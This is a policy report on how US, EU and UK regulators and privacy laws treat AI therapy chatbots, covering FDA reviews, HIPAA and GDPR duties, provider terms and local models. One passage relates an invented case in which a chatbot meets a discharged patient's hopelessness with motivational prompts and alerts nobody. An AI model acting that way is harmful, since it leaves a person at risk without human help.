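Members wanted trials that compared the device with a more demanding control than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so comparing against them can make any treatment that offers attention look more effective than it is. Members also wanted few exclusions, so that participants resembled real patients, and outcomes beyond PHQ-9 scores, such as day-to-day functioning. Trials should also report how often the device missed a safety event. Testing would begin under clinicians' oversight,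 which would loosen in steps.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the safeguards members discussed for this first product. Before prescribing it, a clinician would examine the patient for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan with the patient in case the symptoms worsened. The app could have a single-tap button for getting further help. Its label would include crisis information, warnings against overuse and details of data use, and would explain how the maker had shown that the app worked. Several members also thought it could be useful for the label to name the underlying model. After launch, the maker would monitor the app for drift, overuse and any shift away from its approved purpose, and the prescriber would be able to see how the patient was using it.

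The FDA then asked how the answers would change as the manufacturer expanded.

| Expansion | Evidence members wanted | Safeguards members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for adults already diagnosed | Results equal to supervised use; long-term safety data; mild depression only | Confirmation of the diagnosis, identity checks, clear escalation |
| Diagnosing and treating depression with no clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; validated ways to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials | Stopping or escalating when risk or uncertainty is high |
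| Diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness | A very high bar, including layered assessments, validated biomarkers and long-term research | Robust monitoring and escalation in everyday use |
| Patients up to 21, on prescription | Large controlled trials involving child mental-health specialists | Separate design for each age group, strict limits on use, continuous clinician oversight |

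Without a prescriber, no clinician may have examined the patient, so members were willing to consider over-the-counter use only for mild depression. Zuckerman opposed it for major depression because of the risk of suicide. For a device that works alone, members suggested trials to show that it performs as well as one with human involvement. They also wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. They judged that the AI models of November 2025 could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses, assess severity and detect suicidal intent, though trials of newer models could overturn that judgment.

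Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, warned the committee against rigid rules for each diagnosis, because many patients have more than one disorder. Members saw multiple disorders as a reason for caution and rated the multi-condition device the riskiest of all for adults, since each added condition gives the software more to miss. Jacobson's point seems stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. It is reasonable to let one chatbot address both a patient's low mood and their anxiety once a clinician has ruled out bipolar disorder, which can look like depression, but much less reasonable to rely on the chatbot to rule it out. Members also feared that poorer people would get chatbots while others got human care.

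Members saw some benefit in coping tools for children and adolescents held back by stigma or their parents' resistance, but they were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by minors. Abrams wanted such tools kept from young people until trials had shown them safe and effective in adults. The young people in RAND's survey who already turn to chatbots when they feel low are using products that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

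### What the FDA had done by December 2026

According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker published by an app maker, the FDA had not authorised any generative-AI device for a mental-health condition by 29 September 2026, when its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries. The closest recent clearance was for Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, which is not conversational AI.

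That same month a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised a generative-AI device for any condition. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared a device that uses a language model, made by UpDoc, a company whose AI follows up with patients between visits. The disagreement may be about what counts as a generative-AI device, because Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

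On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative-AI medical devices of all kinds, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The paper sorts each function of a device along two axes. The first is what the function does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The advisory committee had discussed the similar levels of autonomy for self-driving cars as a model. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high. Adding "talk to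 your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking. Reviewers would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that starts with facts can drift into directing the user to act.

Therapy is hard to place on the first axis. A chatbot that listens and reflects back what a user says may not tell anyone to do anything, yet the conversation is itself the treatment. If the woman in the earlier example had been chatting with it about sleep and then written that her family would be better off without her, a reviewer would have to judge the chatbot by its reply to that message.

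The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence, modelled on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A maker would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on benchmarks in up to ten areas. One area covers recognising danger, and a device could fail it by reassuring a user too much or by sending everyone to hospital. Another covers whether emotional manipulation or a long conversation can make the device act outside its purpose. The maker would then confirm the results with real or simulated patients, using one of five methods. These range from replaying old cases to running a prospective trial, which some devices would not need.

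Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and confirmation amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should set the design requirements behind its pass marks when a device's outputs vary.

The most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for closer monitoring after launch. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, supports this, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of a model at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to carry them out. Abrams thinks the agency already too often approves products first and investigates problems later.

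Therapy chatbots are poorly suited to a system that relies on monitoring after launch. Such monitoring works best when failures leave evidence, as when a later scan contradicts an AI's reading of an X-ray. A chatbot user who stops replying may have recovered, lost interest or died, and the app's log looks the same in each case. The maker could follow up with users, but it would need their contact details and consent, and users of an anonymous app may not give either.

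Patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the framework not to apply to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

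Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors and therapists, so if the FDA starts to assess software the way medicine assesses clinicians, it moves towards a role that Illinois and California regard as theirs.

The FDA has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices as "under construction" for the current fiscal year. Until the guidance is published, a company building a therapy chatbot has the committee's advice and a set of questions but no settled standard to meet.

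### A pilot that comes before authorisation

Some patients will get these devices sooner through Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), a pilot the FDA announced in December 2025. It covers digital devices used in a Medicare payment model that rewards providers when patients improve. For the makers it selects, the FDA will not enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation and the usual rules on investigational devices. In return, the makers must collect real-world data, share them with the agency and later apply for authorisation, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*.

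Two of the first four companies in the FDA's digital device pilot work in mental health. Limbic, which also makes the triage aid Limbic Access, offers Unpacked, which uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* describes Unpacked's patients as Medicare enrollees with significant depression or anxiety. SonderMind offers an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

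The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated whether the pilot devices work for these uses. The agency limits the pilot to devices with no potential for serious risk to patients. This limit is hard to reconcile with the views of its own advisers, who listed missed signs of self-harm among the dangers of a depression chatbot, even when prescribed.

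The pilot does have some of the protections they wanted. A clinician remains responsible for each Unpacked patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, and providers must obtain enhanced consent, as Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains. Starting under clinical supervision also matches the committee's advice to loosen oversight in steps. But the pilot may not have a comparison group, and without one, Limbic's data could show that patients improved but not that the voice agent caused the improvement.

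### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its maker's intended purpose, and it excludes software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent assessor called a notified body must examine products in class IIa and above. Most other software falls in class I, where makers generally certify their own products. The maker of a chatbot that only delivers therapy could argue for class I because the chatbot informs nobody's decision, but that argument would fail if the chatbot also made diagnoses.

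The class also matters under the EU's AI Act, which treats an AI device as high-risk if it needs a notified body. The maker of a high-risk device must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law still applies in the meantime.

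Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued guidance on digital mental-health technology in 2025. Under the guidance, makers should consider both a product's purpose and what its software does when deciding whether it is a medical device. A digital leaflet is unlikely to be a device, but software that tailors depression treatment to each user probably is. The guidance explains existing law and adds no new duties. Under the 2002 regulations, makers of software in the lowest-risk class can declare their own compliance, so a product can be a device in Britain without having been independently tested.

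### Can approval keep up with changing models?

Critics say a months-long review makes little sense for a model that changes every few weeks. Small companies are affected most. Grace Chang, who runs Kintsugi, a start-up that screens for depression by analysing voices, told the advisers about long regulatory cycles and uncertainty over who would pay for the product afterwards.

Change control plans partly address this. A maker that wants to improve its chatbot's crisis replies can agree on the tests with the FDA in advance, run them on the new version and release it without a new application. Jacobson suggested a similar arrangement, in which developers test continuously and the FDA audits how they test. Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT wanted makers to open a testing interface to independent researchers, who could simulate crises with invented patients.

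Plans work less well when the change comes from the outside company whose model the app runs on. The discussion paper raises this problem but doesn't solve it. An app maker can try to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. The FDA has also suggested that model developers could file confidential technical details with it, including what notice of updates they promise to give. Filing would be voluntary, though, and the FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose.

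Zuckerman drew the harsher conclusion that an agency short of staff will find it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems. But if nobody can tell whether a new version is still safe, the maker has reason to release fewer versions, and the FDA should still check them. A patient in treatment for depression probably gains little from a new model every month.

### Gaming the wellness line

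The objection that companies can avoid review by choosing their words is harder to answer. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The FDA has also loosened some of its limits on what counts as wellness, which gives companies more room to do so.

The FDA could do more under existing law. Because a product's design and distribution are evidence of its intended use, the agency could argue that an app that takes users through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy is a treatment, whatever its website calls it. That argument would not obviously cover a general-purpose chatbot, which is designed to handle any subject. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young people with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices anyway, because they already act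 as mental-health support. Doing so would probably require a new law, or at least a much broader reading of intended use than the agency has adopted.

The prospect of insurance coverage could lead some makers to seek FDA authorisation voluntarily. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the committee that insurers currently favour FDA-cleared prescription programs and do not cover standalone conversational tools. However, companies that rely on subscriptions or advertising have very little reason to seek authorisation.

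### Authorisation as a liability shield

Abrams supports strict review but warns that once the FDA authorises an autonomous device, the company can cite that decision in its defence when an injured user seeks redress.

A company's protection from injury lawsuits depends partly on how its device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let claims proceed over a device cleared through 510(k). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law blocks many state-law injury claims over devices with premarket approval. The law is less settled for De Novo devices. Premarket approval, the most demanding review, may therefore leave patients with the fewest ways to sue, which is a problem for campaigners who want both rigorous trials and easy access to the courts.

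Congress could resolve this by legislating that authorisation does not bar claims over therapy software. Without such a law, the FDA would still need to specify who is responsible for what. Jacobson would hold developers mainly responsible, but Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily told the committee that at present liability usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice cover. A clinic that prescribes an authorised chatbot could therefore have to pay for a failure in a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

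## The case for hosted models, and the privacy law they must meet

Clinics accept models they cannot inspect mainly because those models are more capable than any they could run themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their strongest models, so clinics must send text to a company's servers to use them. A more capable model should be better at following a long conversation and noticing that a patient's mood has changed since last week.

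Large developers can also pay for testing that no clinic could afford. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, reports that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians in 60 countries review over 600,000 model outputs while developing its health tools. These figures show the scale of the review, but a clinic can't use them to determine how often the finished model fails to recognize that a patient is suicidal.

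Hosting also helps with safety checks. Few patients at any one clinic will describe a suicide plan in a given month, but a company with hundreds of millions of users sees enough such messages to learn which phrasings its safety classifier misses. It can correct the classifier on its own servers, and every user gets the correction at once. A bad update, however, also reaches everyone at once. If the model runs on phones instead, each phone keeps the fault until its owner installs an update.

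A large provider employs security staff who patch its servers and watch for intruders at all hours, while a small practice may have nobody whose job is security. A hosted model also needs little computing power on the user's device, so someone with an old phone can use the same model as someone with a new one. This matters if the tool is meant for people who can't afford care.

A hosted system can also keep a record that clinicians can check. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a briefing for a medical-informatics policy summit, describes an invented case in which clinicians lack access to that record. A care team recommends a chatbot to Nico, a man leaving hospital after a month of treatment that included detox. He tells it things he no longer tells his therapist. The chatbot answers his hopelessness with motivational prompts and alerts nobody. When his family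 raises concerns, his clinicians cannot see the recorded conversations, which are held on a third-party platform. Hosting made an audit trail possible, but the care team needed an agreement that gave them access to it.

### Whom HIPAA binds

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies based more on who holds information than on how sensitive it is. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the law binds "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses, and care providers who carry out certain billing and payment transactions electronically. A therapist who takes only cash and never bills electronically may fall outside it. HIPAA also binds "business associates", which are companies that handle patient data for a covered entity, and their subcontractors.

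Suppose the woman who typed that her family would be better off without her had been using a chatbot provided by her clinic. The clinic is a covered entity, the app maker is its business associate, and the company whose model generates the replies is a subcontractor, so all three have duties under HIPAA. If she had found the app herself, there would usually be no covered entity involved, and HIPAA wouldn't apply to any of the companies. MedCity News (2026) suggests that this is why OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer consumers a business associate agreement, which would be meaningless in that relationship. Consumers depend instead on the company's privacy policy and terms of service, and on the consumer-protection laws described below.

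Information can also lose HIPAA's protection when a patient shares it. A patient may ask her clinic to send her records to an app of her choice, and HHS says HIPAA stops applying once an app unconnected to the clinic has received them. The clinic generally cannot refuse, even if it knows the app does not encrypt the data it stores. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that it was "dangerous" for people to remove this protection by sharing their records with ChatGPT Health.

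Such transfers may soon become more common. A rule published in November 2026 requires clinics to provide records through a patient's health app when they can readily do so (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). Clinics must comply by 19 July 2027.

Nico's case is less clear. For HHS, whether HIPAA covers an app depends on whether the app handles data on behalf of the care provider. His team recommended the chatbot, but HIPAA may not protect anything he typed unless the hospital also supplied it or had an arrangement with its maker.

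Holland & Hart, another law firm, points out that the same chatbot may have a different legal status under a consumer account than under an enterprise one. A therapist who pastes identifiable session notes into a personal ChatGPT account has sent patient data to a company without the required contract. The contract is required even if the therapist shares the notes to treat the patient.

### What HIPAA requires of a clinic

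Before a vendor handles patient data, it must sign a business associate agreement with the clinic. The agreement sets out how the vendor may use the data and requires the vendor to protect it and report security incidents. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the data where feasible.

HHS requires a business associate agreement even with a company that stores only encrypted data and has no key. It exempts firms that only transmit data, as a postal service does. Oregon Health & Science University settled with HHS after storing data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without such an agreement.

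A signed agreement guarantees less than a buyer might assume. HIPAA allows vendors to store data abroad and doesn't require them to let customers audit their security. HHS doesn't certify any product as compliant, so a "HIPAA-certified" badge has no official standing. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns that security certificates such as SOC 2 cannot replace an analysis of the particular system, and that AI tools often keep prompts and logs in ways the buyer never sees.

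Clinics and vendors must also make reasonable efforts to limit the data they use or disclose to the minimum necessary for the purpose, under a rule reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The rule exempts disclosures to a care provider for treatment, but an AI vendor is not normally a care provider, so a clinic shouldn't count on that exemption when deciding how much of a patient's chart to send. A booking assistant doesn't need therapy notes. It is harder to decide what a therapy chatbot needs, because today's messages alone may not show that the patient stopped taking her medication last week.

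HIPAA's Security Rule requires the organizations it covers to analyze the risks to electronic records and use safeguards such as individual logins and logs of who viewed which records. HHS proposed stricter rules in January 2025, after a rise in large breaches. According to Clark Hill, they would require multi-factor authentication, more encryption and closer oversight of vendors. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) reports that the changes have been delayed. The existing rule applies in the meantime.

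The extra protection that HIPAA gives to psychotherapy notes usually doesn't cover a conversation about therapy. Psychotherapy notes are a mental-health professional's own notes on what someone said in a counselling session, and the professional must keep them separate from the rest of the medical record. The Military Health System's *Psychotherapy Notes* (2019) lists exclusions from the definition, such as medication, test results, and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms or progress. A chatbot's transcript doesn't meet the definition because no professional wrote it. A scribe's note loses the extra protection once the therapist files it in the main record.

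This affects who can read the conversation. Patients have no HIPAA right to see psychotherapy notes, but they can generally see the rest of their record. Once the new rule applies, clinics will have 15 days to respond to these requests instead of 30. According to HHS, parents can generally obtain the mental-health information in their child's medical record. A clinic that offers a chatbot to teenagers should decide what goes into that record, check its state's law on minors, and tell the teenagers what their parents may be able to see before they start typing.

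Substance-use treatment records from federally assisted programmes have separate rules, 42 CFR Part 2, which restrict their use against a patient in legal proceedings. HHS issued changes in 2024 that bring these rules closer to HIPAA, and The HIPAA Journal gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for compliance. Whether Part 2 applies depends on where the record comes from. If a patient tells an ordinary depression chatbot that she is drinking every night, her words don't become a Part 2 record just because they concern alcohol.

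Complying with HIPAA won't remove every fear that keeps people from seeking help. The law already allows clinicians to disclose information about members of the armed forces to their commanders when it bears on mission readiness, and the new rule extends this to all uniformed services. A soldier therefore has reason to worry that her commanding officer might hear about her treatment, however good the clinic's contracts are.

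### The law on consumer apps

The United States has no general privacy law to protect people whose data fall outside HIPAA, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and could, for example, pursue a therapy app that promises confidentiality and then shares chats with advertisers.

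The FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule, which Congress ordered in 2009 because companies outside HIPAA were collecting health information. Under this rule, disclosing health information without the user's authorisation can count as a breach, even if no one hacked the company. After a breach affecting 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC within 60 days. Frankfurt Kurnit lists what the company must tell the people affected, including the kinds of data involved.

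The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, when it accused the prescription-discount company GoodRx of repeatedly breaking a promise not to share health information with Facebook, Google and other advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to Loyola University Chicago's *FTC has Health Apps and Wearable Tech Vendors in its Sight*.

The FTC's 2024 amendments to the rule cover most health and wellness apps, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024). In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the rule to health apps. The FTC said the amendments had superseded the statement, as ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps* reports. Covered apps must still report breaches, though a headline such as CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy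 statement requiring health apps to notify customers* could suggest otherwise.

Companies can still contest the rule. It covers health records that can draw information from more than one source, so it fits ChatGPT linked to someone's medical records better than an app that holds only what the user types. The FTC also declined to define "authorization", and Carlton Fields notes that what counts will depend on the facts of each case. A dissenting statement published by the FTC argued that the definitions in the 2024 rule go further than the statute allows, and a company facing a penalty could argue the same in court.

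Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service needs, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Users can demand deletion and sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law but does not let users sue. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that both laws may apply to information people provide to ChatGPT's health feature.

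Geoghegan's broader complaint was that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises, which it can change at any time. That seems too strong for users in Washington, and the FTC could treat a quiet, retroactive change as deceptive. In most states, though, consumers have little else to rely on.

### Europe and Britain

European law protects health information regardless of who holds it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, treats data about a person's mental or physical health as a special category. The woman's message would therefore have special protection in both a clinic's tool and a consumer app, including an American app offered to people in Europe.

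To process such a message, a company needs both a legal basis, such as a contract or a public task, and an exception to the general ban on processing special-category data. Consumer apps will usually need the user's explicit consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Clinics normally use the exception for health care provided under a duty of confidentiality. Training a model is a separate purpose, so a company that can lawfully use a message to reply to a patient cannot assume it may also use the message for training.

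Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data-protection impact assessment if its plans are likely to put people at high risk, for example by processing health data on a large scale. The regulation's preamble indicates that a single practitioner's patient files don't count as large-scale, but a clinic that gives a new AI system to people in distress would struggle to show that it needs no assessment.

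A vendor that handles data only on the clinic's instructions is a "processor". Its contract must cover subcontractors and require the vendor to delete or return the data when the contract ends. The contract must also let the clinic audit the vendor, which HIPAA does not require. A vendor that uses patients' chats to improve its own products becomes a "controller", responsible for that use, and needs its own justification for it.

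Transfers abroad must meet further conditions. If staff in California can open a file stored in Frankfurt, that is usually a transfer to the United States. The parties can rely on an official finding that the destination protects data adequately, but the US finding covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme. Otherwise, they typically sign standard contract clauses and check whether the destination's laws would undermine them.

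The right to deletion is strongest against consumer apps, because a user who withdraws consent often removes the company's only justification for keeping her chats. A clinic can usually refuse to erase a treatment record that it needs for care or must keep by law. Deletion is hardest after training, because a company can remove a conversation from its database and still have a model trained on it.

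### What each privacy control leaves exposed

A promise not to train on user data stops a conversation from influencing future models, but the company may still store the conversation, let staff read it, or have to produce it for a court.

Zero retention deals with most stored copies, but buyers need to check what it covers. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) describes two arrangements for customers who send patient data through the company's API, the connection that lets other companies' software use its models. "Zero Data Retention" covers only eligible features. Under "Modified Abuse Monitoring", OpenAI does not log content for human review, but the customer may still store content on OpenAI's systems so that a feature works. A clinic could easily mistake the second arrangement for the first.

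Even with zero retention, OpenAI may keep the results of its automated safety checks indefinitely. These include the type of check, the date and a confidence score, but none of the conversation. A result could show that a clinic's account triggered a warning on a particular day, though it would not necessarily identify the patient.

Zero retention also removes evidence. If a patient dies and nobody has kept the conversation, investigators can't find out what the chatbot told her. A clinic that chooses this setting should keep its own transcript.

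Storing data in Europe can make it easier to comply with European law and keep the data within the jurisdiction of familiar courts. It doesn't prevent hacking, and the buyer also needs to ask where the model runs and in which countries staff can access the data. A company that stores data in Europe may still have to comply with demands from authorities in its home country.

Encryption protects stored files well if only the clinic holds the key, but an ordinary hosted chatbot has to work on decrypted messages.

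De-identification can take data outside HIPAA. One method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, provided that the clinic doesn't know of a way to identify the person from what remains. The other is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Both are difficult with therapy conversations, because the story itself can identify someone. For example, a message from the only female firefighter in a small town about an affair with the chief could identify her without her name. Under the GDPR, if a clinic replaces names with codes but can reverse the process, the data it holds are still personal.

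Confidential computing comes closest to protecting data while the model uses them. The provider runs the model in a sealed area of a processor, which encrypts its memory so that the rest of the machine cannot read it. Before sending a message, the user's app checks a signed report of which software is running there. It then encrypts the message so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. In principle, the provider's staff cannot read the message.

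The user still has to trust the chip maker and whoever inspected the software. Flaws in the hardware can leak data, and approved software could keep a log. As with a zero-egress app, staff cannot review a crisis unless the system sends out some of the conversation. The provider would probably still need a business associate agreement under HHS's reasoning about encrypted storage.

### What the leading providers' terms allow

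OpenAI's terms vary greatly between products, and the product names can be misleading. A small practice might reasonably buy ChatGPT Business, but OpenAI does not allow patient data covered by HIPAA in it.

| OpenAI product | Patient data under HIPAA | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Not eligible | Chats, which the user can delete |
| ChatGPT Business | Not eligible | Not relevant, since clinics may not use it for patient data |
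| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Allowed if the agreement names them | Content for the length of the contract, unless the customer deletes it or sets a shorter period |
| API | Allowed with an agreement and one of the two retention settings | No content with zero retention and eligible features; safety-check results indefinitely |

ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to care organisations, has a separate guide.

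OpenAI promises consumers who connect their medical records that it will not train its main models on those records, use them to target advertising, or sell personal data. But it reserves the right to disclose information to protect the safety of users or the public, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Therapists also have to break confidentiality in some emergencies, but professional rules limit when they can do so.

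Business customers get stronger promises but must do more themselves. OpenAI forbids the use of patient data with some ChatGPT Enterprise features, including memory and web search, and leaves it to the customer to switch them off. Customers must also keep patient data out of support requests, monitor their staff's use and arrange their own backups. If OpenAI withdraws a customer's retention setting over suspected violations, the customer must stop sending patient data through the API, so a clinic needs a plan for patients who suddenly lose their chatbot.

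Other companies draw similar lines between consumer and business accounts. In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats with Claude, and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed. Google warned in its 2025 notice for the Gemini app that human reviewers might read some conversations, and that it could keep those for up to three years even after the user deleted them. Providers revise such terms often, so a buyer should save the version that applied when it signed.

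### A small clinic's data flows

A hypothetical US clinic with six therapists wants to give patients a chatbot to use between sessions. OpenAI's guide forbids creating ChatGPT accounts for patients, so the clinic hires an app maker that uses OpenAI's API with zero retention. The therapists also use an AI scribe and write letters in ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI does not let customers use its services to maintain the official patient record, so the clinic keeps transcripts in its own record system. State law usually sets how long it must keep them. The clinic would choose the 30-day and 7-day periods below and write them into its contracts, since HIPAA doesn't prescribe them. A clinic in Europe would need processor contracts instead of business associate agreements (BAAs) and have to check each row for data transfers abroad.

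| Data flow | Who holds the data | Contract needed | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's messages to the chatbot | App maker | BAA with the clinic | 30 days, after copying to the clinic's record |
| App maker's storage and backups | Cloud company | BAA with the app maker, even if the cloud company has no key | 30 days, including backups |
| Messages sent to the model | OpenAI | BAA with the app maker, with zero retention switched on | No content after the reply; safety-check results indefinitely |
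| Crisis alert to the on-call therapist | Clinic and its messaging company | BAA if the messaging company stores the alert | 7 days in the messaging system; permanent copy in the record |
| Transcripts and approved notes | Record-system company | BAA with the clinic | Period set by state law |
| Session audio sent to the scribe | Scribe company | BAA with the clinic, plus patient consent where state law requires it | Deleted when the therapist approves the note, or after 7 days |
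| Letters drafted by staff | OpenAI | BAA that names ChatGPT Enterprise | 30 days, if the clinic changes the default |
| Records sent to an app the patient chose | That app's maker | None between the clinic and the app maker | Set by the app's own terms |

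## The case for running the model locally

Most of the contracts in that clinic's table exist because patients' words pass through another company's machines. If the model ran in the clinic or on the patient's phone, OpenAI would never receive those words, so the clinic wouldn't need a promise from it about retention. Bandara and colleagues, who built the zero-egress psychiatric app, call this protection "architectural rather than contractual". A company can't leak, sell or train on words it never receives, even if it later changes its terms.

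Users can confirm that the model is running on their phone by switching to airplane mode and seeing whether the chatbot still answers. The app could still save the conversation and send it later, so a careful buyer would also have an engineer watch its network traffic. With a hosted model, customers have no equally simple way to check that the vendor deleted a log.

A local model also works without an internet connection, which matters in field hospitals, remote clinics and disaster areas. It keeps working if a vendor suspends the clinic's account.

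Running the model locally most benefits people who would otherwise tell nobody about their problems, such as soldiers and prisoners. Bandara and colleagues add refugees, who may have good reason to distrust any institution's records. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) point out in *MindGap* that US military and veterans' health rules restrict sending patients' mental-health data to outside servers, so a military clinic may find a hosted tool very hard to adopt.

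But soldiers mostly fear their commanders and their own records, not cloud companies. A local model helps a soldier who uses it alone. One of the zero-egress app's main functions, though, is drafting notes for clinicians, and if a clinician files one, the soldier's words end up in the same record as before. Bandara and colleagues didn't test whether soldiers would confide more in an app because it runs locally.

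### A hospital's server or a patient's phone

A local model can run on a hospital's server or on the patient's phone. A server can run a far more capable model and let staff see alerts, but the hospital then holds the patient's words. A phone can keep those words from the hospital too, but only a small model fits on it. Evidence about one design is therefore of little use in judging the other.

Memory largely decides which models fit where. To estimate what a model needs, multiply its number of parameters by the bits used to store each one, then divide by eight, because a byte has eight bits:

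memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | Most phones |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A high-memory phone or a laptop |
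| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A desktop computer with plenty of memory |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 117.5 GB | A server with several graphics processors |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A large specialised server |

These figures are minimums. Engineers usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision, and the software needs working memory that grows with the length of the conversation. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a 4-billion-parameter mental-health model on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. The formula gives 2 GB, but the file took up 2.33 GB and the running model used about 3 GB. Quantizing a model can also make it less accurate.

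A clinic can sometimes run a model without a specialised server. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter clinical model that was too big for the graphics cards in two ordinary computers but ran from their main memory. The drawback is that the model runs slowly, which a clinic might accept in a program that summarises notes overnight but not in one that talks to someone in distress.

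### Large models inside hospitals

Hospitals have shown that the server version is practical. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run an assistant inside its closed network since 14 September 2026, using Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. According to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the assistant runs on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors, searches hospital documents and carries out multistep office tasks.

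Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant in everyday use at a European university hospital. It is built into the hospital's record system and based on a 235-billion-parameter model. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital offered it to all its clinicians, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. They mostly used it to find information, summarise records and draft notes. Users sent less feedback than during the pilot, so Yuksel recommends automated monitoring alongside user feedback.

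Smaller hardware can be enough for a narrow task. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* describes 4-bit models that drafted discharge notes on two 48 GB graphics cards inside a hospital.

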